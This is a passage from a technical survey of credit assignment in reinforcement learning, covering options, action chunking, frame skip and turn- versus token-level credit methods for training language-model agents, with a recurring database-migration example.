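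When the agent had to learn by trial and error, options helped it reach the goal much sooner, even in the first episode. Faster credit assignment can't explain that early gain, since no reward had yet arrived. The agent probably reached the goal sooner because walking from hallway to hallway covers more ground than random single moves. But options may slow planning if the initial value estimates are too optimistic or if there are too many options to consider.

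An agent can also learn about an option without completing it or even selecting it. The update above yields one training example per completed option, however long the option lasted. If an option's choices depend only on the current state, the learner can instead update its value after every step, along with the value of any other such option that would have made the same move. In one test, an agent that chose only single moves, at random, still learned the values of hallway options it had never selected.

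### The freedom to stop early

An agent that must finish every option may have to continue one after the situation has changed. Suppose it is partway through option $o$ in state $s$, and continuing has a lower value than choosing again with its usual policy, so $Q(s,o) < V(s)$. Sutton and colleagues proved that if the agent stops and chooses again whenever this happens, its value is no lower in any state, and is higher in every state from which it has some chance of reaching such an interruption.

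The earlier database example illustrates this. After copying the table, the agent has a 0.6 chance of success if it deletes the original early and 0.8 if it keeps it. An agent committed to "get the data out" must delete the original, so its chance is 0.6. If it can stop after copying and choose again, its chance rises to 0.7 if it picks each option half the time, and to 0.8 if it always keeps the original.

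In a navigation task, Sutton and colleagues gave an agent seven options, each leading straight to a landmark. If the agent had to finish every option it started, its best route took 600 steps. Interrupting options early let it cut corners and arrive in 474 steps, while the best possible route in single moves took 425. In another task, moving a mass to a target, interruption reduced the time from over 200 steps to 121 because the mass no longer had to come to rest halfway.

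The agent in these examples keeps most of the planning advantage of long actions and nearly all the flexibility of short ones. However, the theorem assumes that the compared values are correct. If the critic estimates them poorly, the agent could abandon a good plan. The agent also has to observe the world and re-evaluate its choice at every step, which uses up some of the computing time that long actions save.

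### When actions become too short

Shorter actions let an agent react faster, so in principle its best achievable performance can only improve. But each action then affects the outcome less, so a method that learns the values of actions has more trouble telling those values apart. Baird (1993) pointed this out for continuous-time systems in *Advantage Updating*, and Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) later proved it formally in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*.

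The derivation is short. Let $\tau$ be the length of a time step. An action $a$ earns reward at a rate $r(s,a)$ and moves the state at a rate $F(s,a)$, so after one step the new state is about $s + F(s,a)\tau$. The value of the action is

$$Q_\tau(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\tau + \gamma^{\tau}\,V_\tau\big(s + F(s,a)\,\tau\big).$$

As $\tau$ shrinks, the reward term goes to zero, the discount $\gamma^\tau$ goes to 1, and the new state approaches the old one. If the value changes smoothly with the state, then

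$$Q_\tau(s,a) = V_\tau(s) + O(\tau),$$

where $O(\tau)$ is a difference that shrinks at least in proportion to $\tau$. In the limit all actions in a state have the same value, and the values contain no information about which action to choose.

Suppose steering correctly is worth 0.5 more per second than steering wrongly. The two actions then differ in value by 0.05 at ten actions per second, but by only 0.0005 at a thousand per second. A critic with an error of 0.01 can rank them at ten actions per second but not at a thousand.

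Baird's solution was to learn the state's value separately from a rescaled advantage, $(Q - V)/\tau$, which doesn't vanish as the steps get shorter. He compared this method, called advantage updating, with Q-learning on a simple control problem in which the controller moves a single number towards zero. The table gives the number of time steps each method needed to learn the right policy to within 0.001.

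| Length of time step | Q-learning | Advantage updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.3 | 195 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.001 | 9,032 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |

Q-learning did best at an intermediate step length. With shorter steps, its learning time grew roughly in inverse proportion to step length, while advantage updating's learning time stayed constant. Baird had tuned Q-learning's learning rate more carefully, so the comparison if anything favours Q-learning. But the problem was tiny, and the formulas for the estimates could fit the true values exactly.

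Tallec and colleagues tested a neural-network version of their method on five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and making simulated bodies walk. It was fairly robust to the length of the time step on three of them. A standard method based on action values got worse with shorter steps on two tasks and became more erratic on another. Noise dominated the results on the pole-balancing task, and on a running task even the new method seemed to depend on the step length.

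Short steps can also undermine exploration. A common way to explore is to take a random action with some fixed probability at each step. As the steps get shorter, these random actions average out, and Tallec and colleagues proved that the agent's path approaches a single deterministic one. A robot that chooses actions this way a thousand times a second would therefore explore very little.

These results only partly apply to language models. The proof assumes that a short action changes the state only slightly. This may be true of many tokens, but a single token in a table's name can determine which data the agent deletes. The experiments also left out PPO and other methods that learn only from the current policy's own behaviour. Some of these methods may be unaffected by step length if they are set up suitably. The theory is therefore a reason to expect a critic to have trouble ranking many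 small actions, but it is much weaker evidence against token-level training in general.

### Frame skip

Atari games provided early evidence that the length of an action can determine whether an agent learns. The games run at 60 frames per second, and a setting called *frame skip* sets how many frames the agent's last action repeats for before it chooses again. In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) trained agents on six games with skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180 frames, keeping all other settings the same within each game.

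Agents did better with a high skip in four of the six games. In Seaquest, they did best with a skip of 180, choosing an action only once every three seconds. In Q*Bert, agents with a skip of 20 averaged 3,380 points, compared with 2,165 for a similar earlier method that skipped no frames. Agents did best with low skips in Pong and Breakout, where the player must get a paddle to the ball in time, and in Breakout they always scored zero with a skip of 180.

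The agents learned by neuroevolution, which keeps and varies the networks that score well and doesn't estimate action values, so Baird's argument about vanishing differences between those values can't explain the gains. Braylan and colleagues suggested that holding an action for longer makes behaviour more varied and makes it easier to connect events that are far apart in time. But frame skip also changes how often the agent looks at the screen, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the length of the action. The score was also the best any agent had achieved so far, which could favour settings with erratic results. Six years later, *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still treated the benefit of skips as long as 180 frames as something that needed explaining.

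### Exploration or credit assignment?

Long actions can help because information about rewards reaches earlier decisions faster or because the agent explores better. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang et al., 2019) tried to separate these explanations. In its four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push blocks out of the way or to a target. Hierarchical agents did well, while non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress. In the best hierarchical agent, a high-level policy chose a position to reach every ten steps, and a low-level policy moved the joints to get there.

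The paper considers four possible benefits of high-level actions. They last longer, which might help either training or exploration. They are also more meaningful, because "go two metres left" is closer to what matters in the task than a set of joint torques, and this might also help either training or exploration.

They first varied the two lengths separately. The number of steps covered by each training update mattered mainly in two tasks, where more than one step was enough and longer updates brought no consistent further gain. The number of steps between new choices during exploration had a somewhat stronger effect, in three of the four tasks. But even an agent that chose a new position at every step made real progress, so duration alone couldn't explain the gap.

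The next experiment added a "shadow" agent with no hierarchy, which chose joint torques directly. Its training data was 70% its own experience and 30% the hierarchical agent's, so it didn't have to discover good behaviour by itself. If high-level actions made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have done worse than the hierarchical agent. It did about as well in three tasks and slightly worse in the fourth, provided that its updates used *multi-step rewards*, which add up the rewards of several steps before relying on the critic. An ordinary agent that used multi-step rewards but trained only on its own experience still failed.

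Finally, they gave ordinary agents better ways to explore. One method alternated between an agent that pursued the task and another that walked to random positions. The other method trained five agents on the same task and switched between them at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks, and keeping the same agent in control for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step.

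| Possible benefit of high-level actions | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Longer training steps | Important, but multi-step rewards achieve the same |
| Longer exploration | Important, also without a hierarchy |
| More meaningful actions in training | Negligible |
| More meaningful actions in exploration | Important, also without a hierarchy |

So most of the gain came from exploration, and the part due to credit assignment did not require long actions. Nachum and colleagues didn't estimate what percentage of the gain came from each, and their experiments couldn't easily provide one, because good experience and multi-step rewards were both necessary. They also found that using separate networks for different policies helped, with or without a hierarchy. All four tasks used the same simulated robot and all the hierarchies used a fixed action length, so the result might not hold for other kinds of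 problem. Still, it is a good reason to be suspicious when someone attributes a hierarchical agent's success to better credit assignment without controlling for exploration.

### Why learned options shrink or grow

In the rooms example, people designed the options. The *option-critic* method instead learns options from reward, including when to stop them. It adjusts the stopping rule using $A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$, the advantage of continuing option $o$ in state $s$ over choosing afresh (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017, *When Waiting is not an Option*). Training makes the option less likely to stop in that state if the advantage is positive, and more likely if it is negative.

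This rule is sensible in each state, but it can produce options of useless lengths. If the agent always picks the option with the highest value, $V(s)$ equals that value, so the best option has an advantage of zero and no option has a positive one. Training therefore pushes every other option towards stopping and never pushes any option towards continuing. Small changes in the estimates also change which option ranks highest, so over time each option may learn to stop almost everywhere, and the agent is back to choosing at almost every step.

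The opposite can happen if the agent chooses with some randomness, because $V(s)$ is then an average and the best option has a positive advantage. If one option becomes the best in every state, training lowers its chance of stopping until it runs for the whole episode. It is then an ordinary policy for the entire task, and the other options have no use. In both cases the return does not favor a moderate length, because single steps are enough to achieve the best possible return.

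Harb and colleagues argued that the reason to want longer options is that deciding takes effort. They introduced a *deliberation cost* $\eta$, a penalty the agent receives each time it switches options. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, its average penalty per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$. Ignoring discounting, this is $\eta$ for an option that stops after one step and $\eta/10$ for one that lasts ten steps on average.

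The cost $\eta$ adds a margin to the stopping rule, because training now uses $A(s,o) + \eta$ instead of $A(s,o)$. If the best option in a state is worth 0.80 and the current one 0.79, the advantage is −0.01, and without a cost training favours stopping. With $\eta = 0.02$, the sum is +0.01 and training favours continuing. The agent now learns to drop an option only when it is worse than the best one by more than the margin, so small estimation errors no longer cut it short.

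With a penalty for switching options, Harb and colleagues reported better performance on Atari games and options that were easier to interpret. But if the penalty is too small, options can still become shorter, and if it is too large, the agent will keep following a poor option to avoid it. Unlike the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, a switching penalty doesn't cancel over a run, so it can change which policy is best. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with a learned one that depends on the state and the option. The penalty could then be small when the situation calls for a switch and larger when it doesn't.

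### Action chunks

A simpler way to lengthen actions is to predict several at once and carry them out without checking the results in between. Roboticists call such a sequence an *action chunk* and first used it widely to imitate human demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) applies it to reinforcement learning by treating the whole chunk as one action for both the policy and the critic.

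Their main argument is that chunks reduce a risk of using multi-step rewards when the training data comes from an older policy. Suppose an old version of the database agent usually deleted the original too early. A multi-step update for "copy the table" would then include the consequences of those early deletions, although the current agent might act differently after copying. A critic for chunks estimates the value of "copy, then delete" as a unit. The rewards in the data followed from that sequence, so the update can use several steps of reward without counting a later mistake against the copy.

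This advantage is most reliable when the recorded actions didn't depend on unpredictable events within the chunk. For example, suppose an agent deletes a file only after seeing that the copy succeeded. "Copy, then delete" appears in its logs only when the copy was good, so the sequence looks safe. An agent that commits to both commands in advance would also delete the original after a failed copy.

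Li and colleagues tested chunks of five actions on 25 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes, solves puzzles or handles other objects, with a reward only for success. They built single-step, multi-step and chunked versions of three learning methods. Each agent first trained on recorded behaviour, then continued with a million steps of its own practice. The table gives final success rates in percent, averaged over all tasks.

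| Learning method | Single-step updates | Multi-step updates | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several sampled actions | 63 | 50 | 86 |
| FQL | 58 | 57 | 86 |
| IFQL | 47 | 44 | 59 |

Chunks helped all three methods, most of all on the hardest tasks, whereas multi-step updates alone did not help on average. With four cubes, chunks raised the first method from 12% to 73%.

Part of this gain probably came from exploration again. Early in training, the chunked agent's arm paused less often and reached a wider range of positions. Chunks alone were not enough. Another method, which started from scratch with nothing to keep its actions close to the recorded ones, fell from 67% to 61% when it switched to chunks. The successful versions chose among sequences that resembled the recorded behaviour, which seems to be an important part of why they worked.

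On the tasks with three cubes, results improved as chunks grew longer, up to ten actions. Agents using chunks of 25 learned faster at first but ended up worse, and those using chunks of 50 never succeeded.

### Long tasks with plenty of data

If longer steps helped only with exploration, agents trained on a large and varied set of recorded behaviour should not need them. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four difficult tasks with simulated robots. The agents learned entirely from recorded data, with up to a billion steps per environment, about a thousand times the usual amount. The data covered the necessary behaviour well, so the agents had no need to explore.

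None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, even with the full billion steps, and all four failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Networks up to 35 times larger helped somewhat on some tasks but didn't solve the problem. The same methods could handle versions with fewer objects, which suggests that task length was the obstacle.

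Park and colleagues attribute much of this to bootstrapping, which trains each value estimate on a later one, so errors accumulate backward from the goal. They isolated the effect with a simulated combination lock, where the agent must choose the correct one of two actions in every state and a mistake sends it back to the start. With 4,096 states, one-step updates pass the goal's value through thousands of successive estimates, while 64-step updates pass it through only 64. As the lock got longer, performance fell faster with one-step updates than with 64-step updates, and one-step updates also produced larger errors in the value estimates.

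On the robot tasks, multi-step updates substantially improved results, and in some cases they raised the final level of performance. SHARSA, the method the paper introduces, also shortens the policy's horizon by choosing intermediate goals, and it generally improved the most with more data.

This is more consistent with Nachum and colleagues' findings than it may seem. Both teams found that multi-step updates make credit assignment easier without the agent having to commit to long actions. Credit assignment probably looked less important in the earlier study because its updates needed to cover only a few steps. Over thousands of steps, accumulated error can become the main obstacle even when exploration isn't a problem. The robot-arm results showed that multi-step updates aren't always safe, so the choice between them and long actions may depend on how closely the recorded behaviour matches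 the current agent's.

### Slower reactions and more possible actions

The clearest drawback of a long action is that the agent can't respond to what happens during it. An agent that sends the copy and delete commands together can't notice that the copy failed before the delete runs. Frame skip had the same effect in Breakout, where the ball was gone before the agent's next decision. Li and colleagues suspected that slow reactions were one reason their longest chunks failed, and they warn that chunking may do poorly wherever rapid feedback is essential. They give no general rule for choosing the length beyond tuning it to the task.

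The other likely reason was that so many actions are hard to predict at once. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. With four moves available at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten moves. A learner can't try them all, so it needs a way to narrow the choices. Hallway options reduce them to a handful, but the agent may then be unable to stop in the middle of a room. Staying close to recorded behaviour also narrows the choices, but this only works if someone has recorded useful behaviour.

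Baird described the reverse exchange, in which an agent can avoid searching a continuous range of actions by dividing each time step into a hundred shorter ones and moving its setting up or down by a hundredth each time. The agent then has only two possible actions but makes a hundred times as many decisions. Similarly, a language model that writes a command token by token makes more decisions but never has to compare all possible commands.

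## How is credit divided within a language-model agent's run?

When a whole run gets a single score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same credit as the sound work after it. The update still points in the right direction on average, but the trainer needs more runs to find that direction as runs get longer.

Zhang reports that in RAGEN, a 2025 framework for training agents, agents that received one score per run fell into an "echo trap" in which they kept repeating the same action, such as calling one tool with the same parameters. This finding comes from one study and may not hold generally. Zhang considers run-level credit workable for single answers to maths problems, which contain fewer critical decisions.

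### What would correct credit be?

Zhang proposes a causal definition. Take one unit of a run, replace it with something else, keep the rest of the procedure fixed, and compare the returns:

$$\Delta_u(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{u\leftarrow a}) - R(\tau^{u\leftarrow a'})\big], \qquad a' \sim q.$$

Here $u$ is the unit, $a$ is what the agent did there, and $a'$ is a replacement drawn from a distribution $q$. The symbol $\rho$ specifies how the agent continues, when the run ends and how the trainer scores it. The versions with $a$ and $a'$ start from the same state, but the later text may differ because the agent reacts to the replacement.

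The credit for an action depends on $q$ and $\rho$. Different choices of them define different questions, so the same action can have several correct credits. In the running example, the agent has a 0.6 chance of success if it deletes the original right after copying, and 0.8 if it keeps it. If the replacement is always to keep the original, the deletion's credit is −0.2. If the replacement is whatever the agent usually does, which is to delete half the time, the credit is −0.1, the same as the advantage. If an engineer with a full backup takes over after turn 2, the deletion may make no difference.

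Zhang proves that if an experimenter restores the exact state before the unit and runs both versions from there under the same protocol, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of this quantity. For an agent, that state includes the environment as well as the transcript. Feeding the transcript back to the model doesn't restore a deleted table, so the experimenter also needs a snapshot of the database.

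Text logs alone may not even settle whether an action helped or hurt. To put Zhang's proof in terms of the example, suppose that every logged migration succeeded, half of them with early deletion and half with late deletion. The agent deleted early whenever it saw a certain warning, but the logs left the warning out. Two different worlds could produce these logs:

- The warning meant that the disk was nearly full, so late deletion would have failed on those machines. On the others, either order worked. Early deletion then raises the chance of success by 0.5 on average.
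- Machines without the warning had an unreliable copying tool, so early deletion would have failed there. On the others, either order worked. Early deletion then lowers the chance of success by 0.5.

Hidden confounding requires something outside the logs to influence both the agent's choice and the result. If the trainer has the complete text that the model read, and the model sometimes chose each option at random given that text, comparing runs with identical text is fair, even if the database hides things from the agent. The comparison can be unfair when a method compares steps whose histories match only in part.

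Credits calculated by replacement also may not add up to the reward. Suppose the migration succeeds, for a reward of 1, only if the agent both copies the table and loads the copy. Removing either step turns a success into a failure, so each step gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2. SCAR, a 2025 method for segments of a model's output, uses Shapley values from game theory. A step's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the reward when it joins the other steps, averaged over every order in which the steps could join. Copying and loading each add 0 when they join first and 1 when they join second, so each gets 0.5. Shapley credits always sum to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, and a step that never makes a difference gets nothing. An exact calculation for $n$ segments needs the result of all $2^n$ subsets, over a million for 20 segments, so SCAR estimates the values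 from a sample.

Shapley values still depend on how the run is divided into steps. If copying is split into two necessary steps, exporting the table's structure and exporting its rows, the run has three necessary steps that each get a third of the credit, so copying as a whole gets two thirds instead of a half. Exact token advantages avoid this problem within a turn, because they sum to the turn's advantage however they are grouped. Computing Shapley values for an agent also requires deciding what a run without the copying step looks like, since the agent would be unlikely to go on to load a file that doesn't exist.

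### Restarting a run from the middle

The most direct way to estimate credit is to restart the agent at an intermediate point and count how often it succeeds. VinePPO (2025), as Zhang describes it, replaces PPO's critic with such counts. From a point with text $h_t$, it samples $K$ continuations and averages their rewards:

$$V(h_t) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\tau_t^{(k)}).$$

If 14 of 20 continuations succeed after the copy and 12 of 20 succeed after the deletion, the estimated values are 0.7 and 0.6, so the deletion's credit is −0.1. But the standard error of that difference is about 0.15, so 20 continuations are too few to show that the deletion did any harm. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 180 continuations at each point. Training can tolerate noisier estimates because it averages over many runs, but the compute needed grows with every point the method evaluates, up to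 $K$ continuations for each token. VinePPO did better than PPO on two standard sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH.

Segment Policy Optimization (2025) saves computation by evaluating fewer points. It divides the reasoning where one subproblem ends and the next begins, such as between setting up an equation and solving it, and compares the results of continuations that share the text up to that point.

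Both methods come from work on mathematics, where restarting requires little more than the text. Restarting an agent also requires restoring its environment. Zhang notes that resetting a container or browser session can take seconds to minutes, and some effects, such as a message to a customer, can't be reset at all. HCAPO (2026) avoids resets by having a language model read the finished run and generate alternative continuations for each turn. This takes far fewer resources, but the resulting scores depend on the model's predictions, which may differ from what would have happened in the real environment. Zhang therefore treats the scores as relative to the model unless someone has checked them against real restarts.

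### Comparing choices made in the same situation

Sometimes several runs of a task pass through the same situation anyway, and the trainer can compare them without making new branches. GiGPO, short for Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (2025), collects all the steps at which the agent saw the same observation. If $g_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, the step's advantage is

$$A^{S}_t = \frac{g_t - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)},$$

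where the mean and standard deviation are those of the steps in that collection. GiGPO adds a fixed multiple of this to the run-level advantage, $A^E_t$, which it calculates much as GRPO does.

Suppose four migration runs reach the message "copy complete". Two delete the original immediately, and one of those runs fails. The other two keep the original and succeed. Without discounting or division by the standard deviation, the deletion in the failed run gets −0.75 and the other three steps get +0.25 each. Deleting therefore averages −0.25 and keeping averages +0.25, even though one of the deletions was in a successful run.

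GiGPO needs neither a critic nor extra runs, and its reported gains are large. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes GiGPO's published success rates on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.8% | 86.7% |
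| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 75.2% |

These gains don't show that the step advantages are correct, because two steps can share an observation but have different histories. Runs with early disk warnings might keep the original more often and also fail more often for other reasons, which would make keeping the original look harmful. The history would then be a hidden influence, like the missing warning in the earlier example.

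The method also depends on situations that recur. A kitchen in ALFWorld has a limited number of states, while the number of states in a file system is practically endless. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) studies agents that work through a command line, where nearly every observation can be unique. With the same 14-billion-parameter model and training configuration, GiGPO scored lower on seven of nine groups of tasks than GSPO, which gives every part of a run the same credit.

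Su and Wen compare commands instead of observations. Their method, A³, parses each shell command into a tree, ignores details such as particular file paths, and measures how many edits would turn one command's structure into another's. Runs with similar commands so far count as being in the same abstract state. An action's credit then includes the average return of runs that took a similar action from that state, minus the average return of all runs that reached that state. A³ beat GSPO on eight of the nine groups, and on one set of file-editing tasks it raised the share of exact matches from 10.9% to 26.5%. Because it ignores details, however, A³ can treat deleting the wrong table as the same action as deleting the right one.

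### Rewards and critics for single turns

Another option is to score each turn directly. Wei and colleagues (2025), whose work Zhang summarizes, use automatic checks for turns with verifiable results and a language-model judge for the rest. This combination outperformed either method alone. In the migration, a program could check that the copy has as many rows as the original. The judge would have to decide whether deleting the original at that moment was wise, because a deletion that runs without errors passes any simple check.

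IGPO (2025) needs no separate standard for each type of turn. It rewards a turn for raising the logarithm of the estimated chance of success:

$$c_t = \log P(\text{success} \mid h_{1:t}) - \log P(\text{success} \mid h_{1:t-1}).$$

In the database run, the four turns get credit of about +0.34, −0.15, +0.29 and +0.22, compared with ordinary changes in value of +0.2, −0.1, +0.2 and +0.2. The signs agree, but the logarithm gives an early gain more credit than an equal gain near the end. The method depends on an accurate estimate of the chance of success, particularly for runs that are going badly, because the logarithm falls without limit as the chance approaches zero.

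ArCHer (2024) was an early attempt to learn to assign credit at two levels. A high-level critic estimates the value of each complete turn, and it can learn from stored runs of older policies. A low-level policy learns to write the turn token by token, with the critic's estimate as its reward. The critic might learn that deleting early has a low value, and the low-level policy would receive its reward at the end of a paragraph instead of at the end of the migration. Zhang reports that PPO with run-level rewards failed to learn effective multi-turn behaviour in ArCHer's experiments, while the two-level method succeeded.

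### Turn or token?

By 2026, researchers widely agreed that long runs need finer credit than a single score for the whole run, but they disagreed on how fine it should be. Standard training frameworks also differ in what they treat as an action. According to *Agent-R1*, veRL and slime use tokens, while Agent Lightning uses whole steps.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, make the case for the turn. The environment changes only after a complete output, so their critic estimates the value just before each turn begins, and all tokens in the turn share one advantage. They also clip whole turns, which raises the question of how to compare turns of different lengths. If $z_i$ is the logarithm of token $i$'s importance ratio and the turn has $L$ tokens, several possible ratios have the form

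$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{L^{\alpha}}\sum_{i=1}^{L} z_i\Big).$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the exact ratio for the turn, and long turns leave the clipping range more often than short ones. With $\alpha = 1$, it is the geometric mean used in GSPO, and long turns leave the range less often. In a toy simulation with $\alpha = 1/2$, long and short turns left the range about equally often, because the sum of $L$ independent fluctuations typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{L}$. CAPO uses this square-root scaling after subtracting the average change per token. The changes to neighbouring tokens in a real command are unlikely to be independent, and the scaled ratio no longer corrects exactly for outdated data. CAPO still outperformed the baselines it was tested against on question answering, searches for academic papers, and text-based household and shopping tasks.

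*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite. Treating each token as an action scored 89.8 and 66.8 on two measures, while the better of two turn-level versions scored 87.3 and 62.8. But the comparison may have disadvantaged the turn-level versions, which estimated a turn's value from predictions made at the turn's own tokens, using either the average or the last prediction. By the last token the deletion command is almost complete, so an accurate critic would already have lowered its estimate, and subtracting that estimate would remove much of the penalty for the deletion. CAPO avoids this by estimating the value before the turn starts.

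In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared assigning credit to tokens with assigning it to turns on several tasks. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, token-level PPO solved 35.4% of the puzzles and turn-level PPO solved 78.1%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the figures were 40.6% and 50.7%. But on WebShop, token-level PPO did slightly better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The turn-level version also used ratios and clipping for whole turns, so these gaps can't be entirely due to how credit was assigned.

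The VETTA method combines turn-level and token-level credit with the same formula as Multiscale Policy Optimization. It adds token adjustments to the turn's advantage, centring them so that they average zero within the turn. Unlike Multiscale Policy Optimization, VETTA keeps a separate importance ratio for each token. Its critic has two outputs, one trained to predict turn values and the other token values. An ablation on WebShop varied the policy's credit and the critic's training targets.

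| Credit for the policy | Critic trained on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Tokens | 44.8% |
| Turn | Turns | 68.0% |
| Token | Both | 67.4% |
| Turn | Both | 59.8% |
| Turn plus token, without centring | Both | 55.0% |
| Turn plus centred token adjustments | Both | 72.8% |

Whether turns or tokens work better as the unit of credit depends on how the critic is trained. Turns were far better when each critic learned only its own unit, but tokens were better when the critic learned both. This suggests that part of the dispute is about how well a critic can learn values at each level, rather than which unit deserves the credit. Centring the token advantages also mattered a great deal, because without it they shift the credit of the whole turn, which the turn advantage has already set.

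With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, VETTA succeeded on 91.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, about six points above the best alternative on each. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its lead was about one point (95.5% against 94.3% on ALFWorld, and 76.0% against 75.2% on WebShop). Chen and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times but not the training, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that VETTA is better.

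FACTOR (Chen et al., 2026) also sets the credit per turn and then divides it among tokens. It multiplies the turn's credit by token weights that are never negative and average 1, and it applies these weights only to the tokens of the executable action. If the deletion turn has a credit of −0.1, two tokens with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 get −0.05 and −0.15. No token in a harmful turn can get positive credit. VETTA allows positive credit in such a turn, which is useful if the turn contains a sensible check before a bad command, but an inaccurate critic can then more easily reward the wrong tokens.

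### Which tokens matter?

FACTOR's focus on the executable action has some support from *Resolving Action Bottleneck*. In its Sokoban experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, only about 4% of the tokens belonged to the action, and the rest were reasoning. If every token counts equally, the reasoning dominates the update. The method, ActFocus, therefore gives each token a weight:

$$w_t = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{for reasoning tokens,}\\[2pt] 1 + \beta\,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\dfrac{E_t - \mu_E}{\sigma_E}\right) & \text{for action tokens.}\end{cases}$$

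The token's energy $E_t$ measures how uncertain a frozen copy of the model is at that position, and $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are its mean and standard deviation over the action tokens in the batch. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, the action's share of the total weight in Sokoban rises from 4% to about 29%.

The argument for these weights starts from a correlation. On tasks where the frozen model was more uncertain about action tokens, the results of repeated runs varied more (a correlation of 0.54). Uncertainty about reasoning tokens had no such relation to the results. This evidence compares tasks and doesn't test what happens when a particular token changes, so it can't show that reasoning has little influence.

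The training results are stronger evidence. ActFocus beat ordinary PPO in every configuration, and on Sudoku it raised a very small model from 16.2% to 81.4%. On WebShop with the 3-billion-parameter model, PPO chose the correct product 22.7% of the time. Reducing only the weight of reasoning raised this to 29.7%, and also weighting the action tokens by uncertainty raised it to 39.8% at the best value of $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ lowered it to 25.4%. Reasoning still needed some of the credit, because giving it no weight eventually made training collapse on WebShop, where the agent has to reformulate searches and compare products.

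Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *APPO*, looked for influential choices by restarting runs from individual tokens. The points of highest uncertainty were spread throughout the reasoning and not concentrated at tool calls. Uncertainty alone was a poor guide, however. It picked out words that can redirect an argument, such as "verify", but also rare nouns such as "november". APPO therefore multiplies two standardized scores for each token $i$:

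$$\text{score}_i = z(\Omega_i)\cdot z(H_i), \qquad \Omega_i = \exp\Big(\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\log\rho_j\Big).$$

$H_i$ is the model's uncertainty when it chooses the token, and $\rho_j$ is the importance ratio of a later token. $\Omega_i$, which APPO clips to a narrow range, is large if recent training has made the text after the token more probable. APPO starts new branches at the highest-scoring tokens and uses a similar term to give extra weight to tokens that seem influential.

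On five sets of knowledge questions, APPO averaged 58.1 with a 7-billion-parameter model. ARPO, an earlier method that branches just after tool calls, averaged 52.7 with the same budget of 16 runs and branches per question. Without the extra weight for influential tokens, APPO's average fell to 54.7. So only about 2 points of its 5.4-point lead could come from branching in different places, and those 2 points also include the effect of calculating advantages differently. The result is clearer evidence for finer credit than for the claim that tool calls are the wrong place to branch.

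ActFocus and APPO could both be right about where the important tokens are, although they seem to disagree. A token has a large advantage only if something is still undecided when the model writes it. If the agent's reasoning ends with "the copy is safe, so I will delete the original", the command that follows is nearly certain and has almost no advantage. The agent made the decision earlier, perhaps at the word "safe". If the reasoning only lists two options, the agent chooses when it writes the command. The important tokens may therefore be in the reasoning or the command, depending on the task, the model and how much training it has had, and a fixed rule that favours either part will sometimes be wrong.

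### Letting the unit vary

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment*, or GACA, doesn't choose one unit for the whole run. It starts with GiGPO's two advantages, one for the run and one for the step, and mixes them in different proportions at each step:

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^E_t + \lambda_t\,A^S_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1).$$

$c_t$ measures how surprising the response was. It is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, divided by the run's average for that quantity. A response of average surprise has $c_t = 1$ and gets 75% of its credit from the step-level comparison. A response at least twice as surprising as average gets all of its credit from that comparison. The idea is that a surprising response probably reflects a real choice between actions, so comparing it with other choices in the same situation is more informative.

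The ablation used ALFWorld and a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Run only | 85.94% |
| Step only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.05% |
| Mixture set by surprise | 96.88% |
| Same surprise scores, shuffled within each run | 88.54% |

Neither unit was clearly better alone, but mixing them equally gained about seven points, and varying the mixture gained almost four more. As a control, the shuffled version gave similar weights to the wrong steps, and it did worse than a fixed mixture. So the surprise scores seem to contain useful information about where step-level credit helps.

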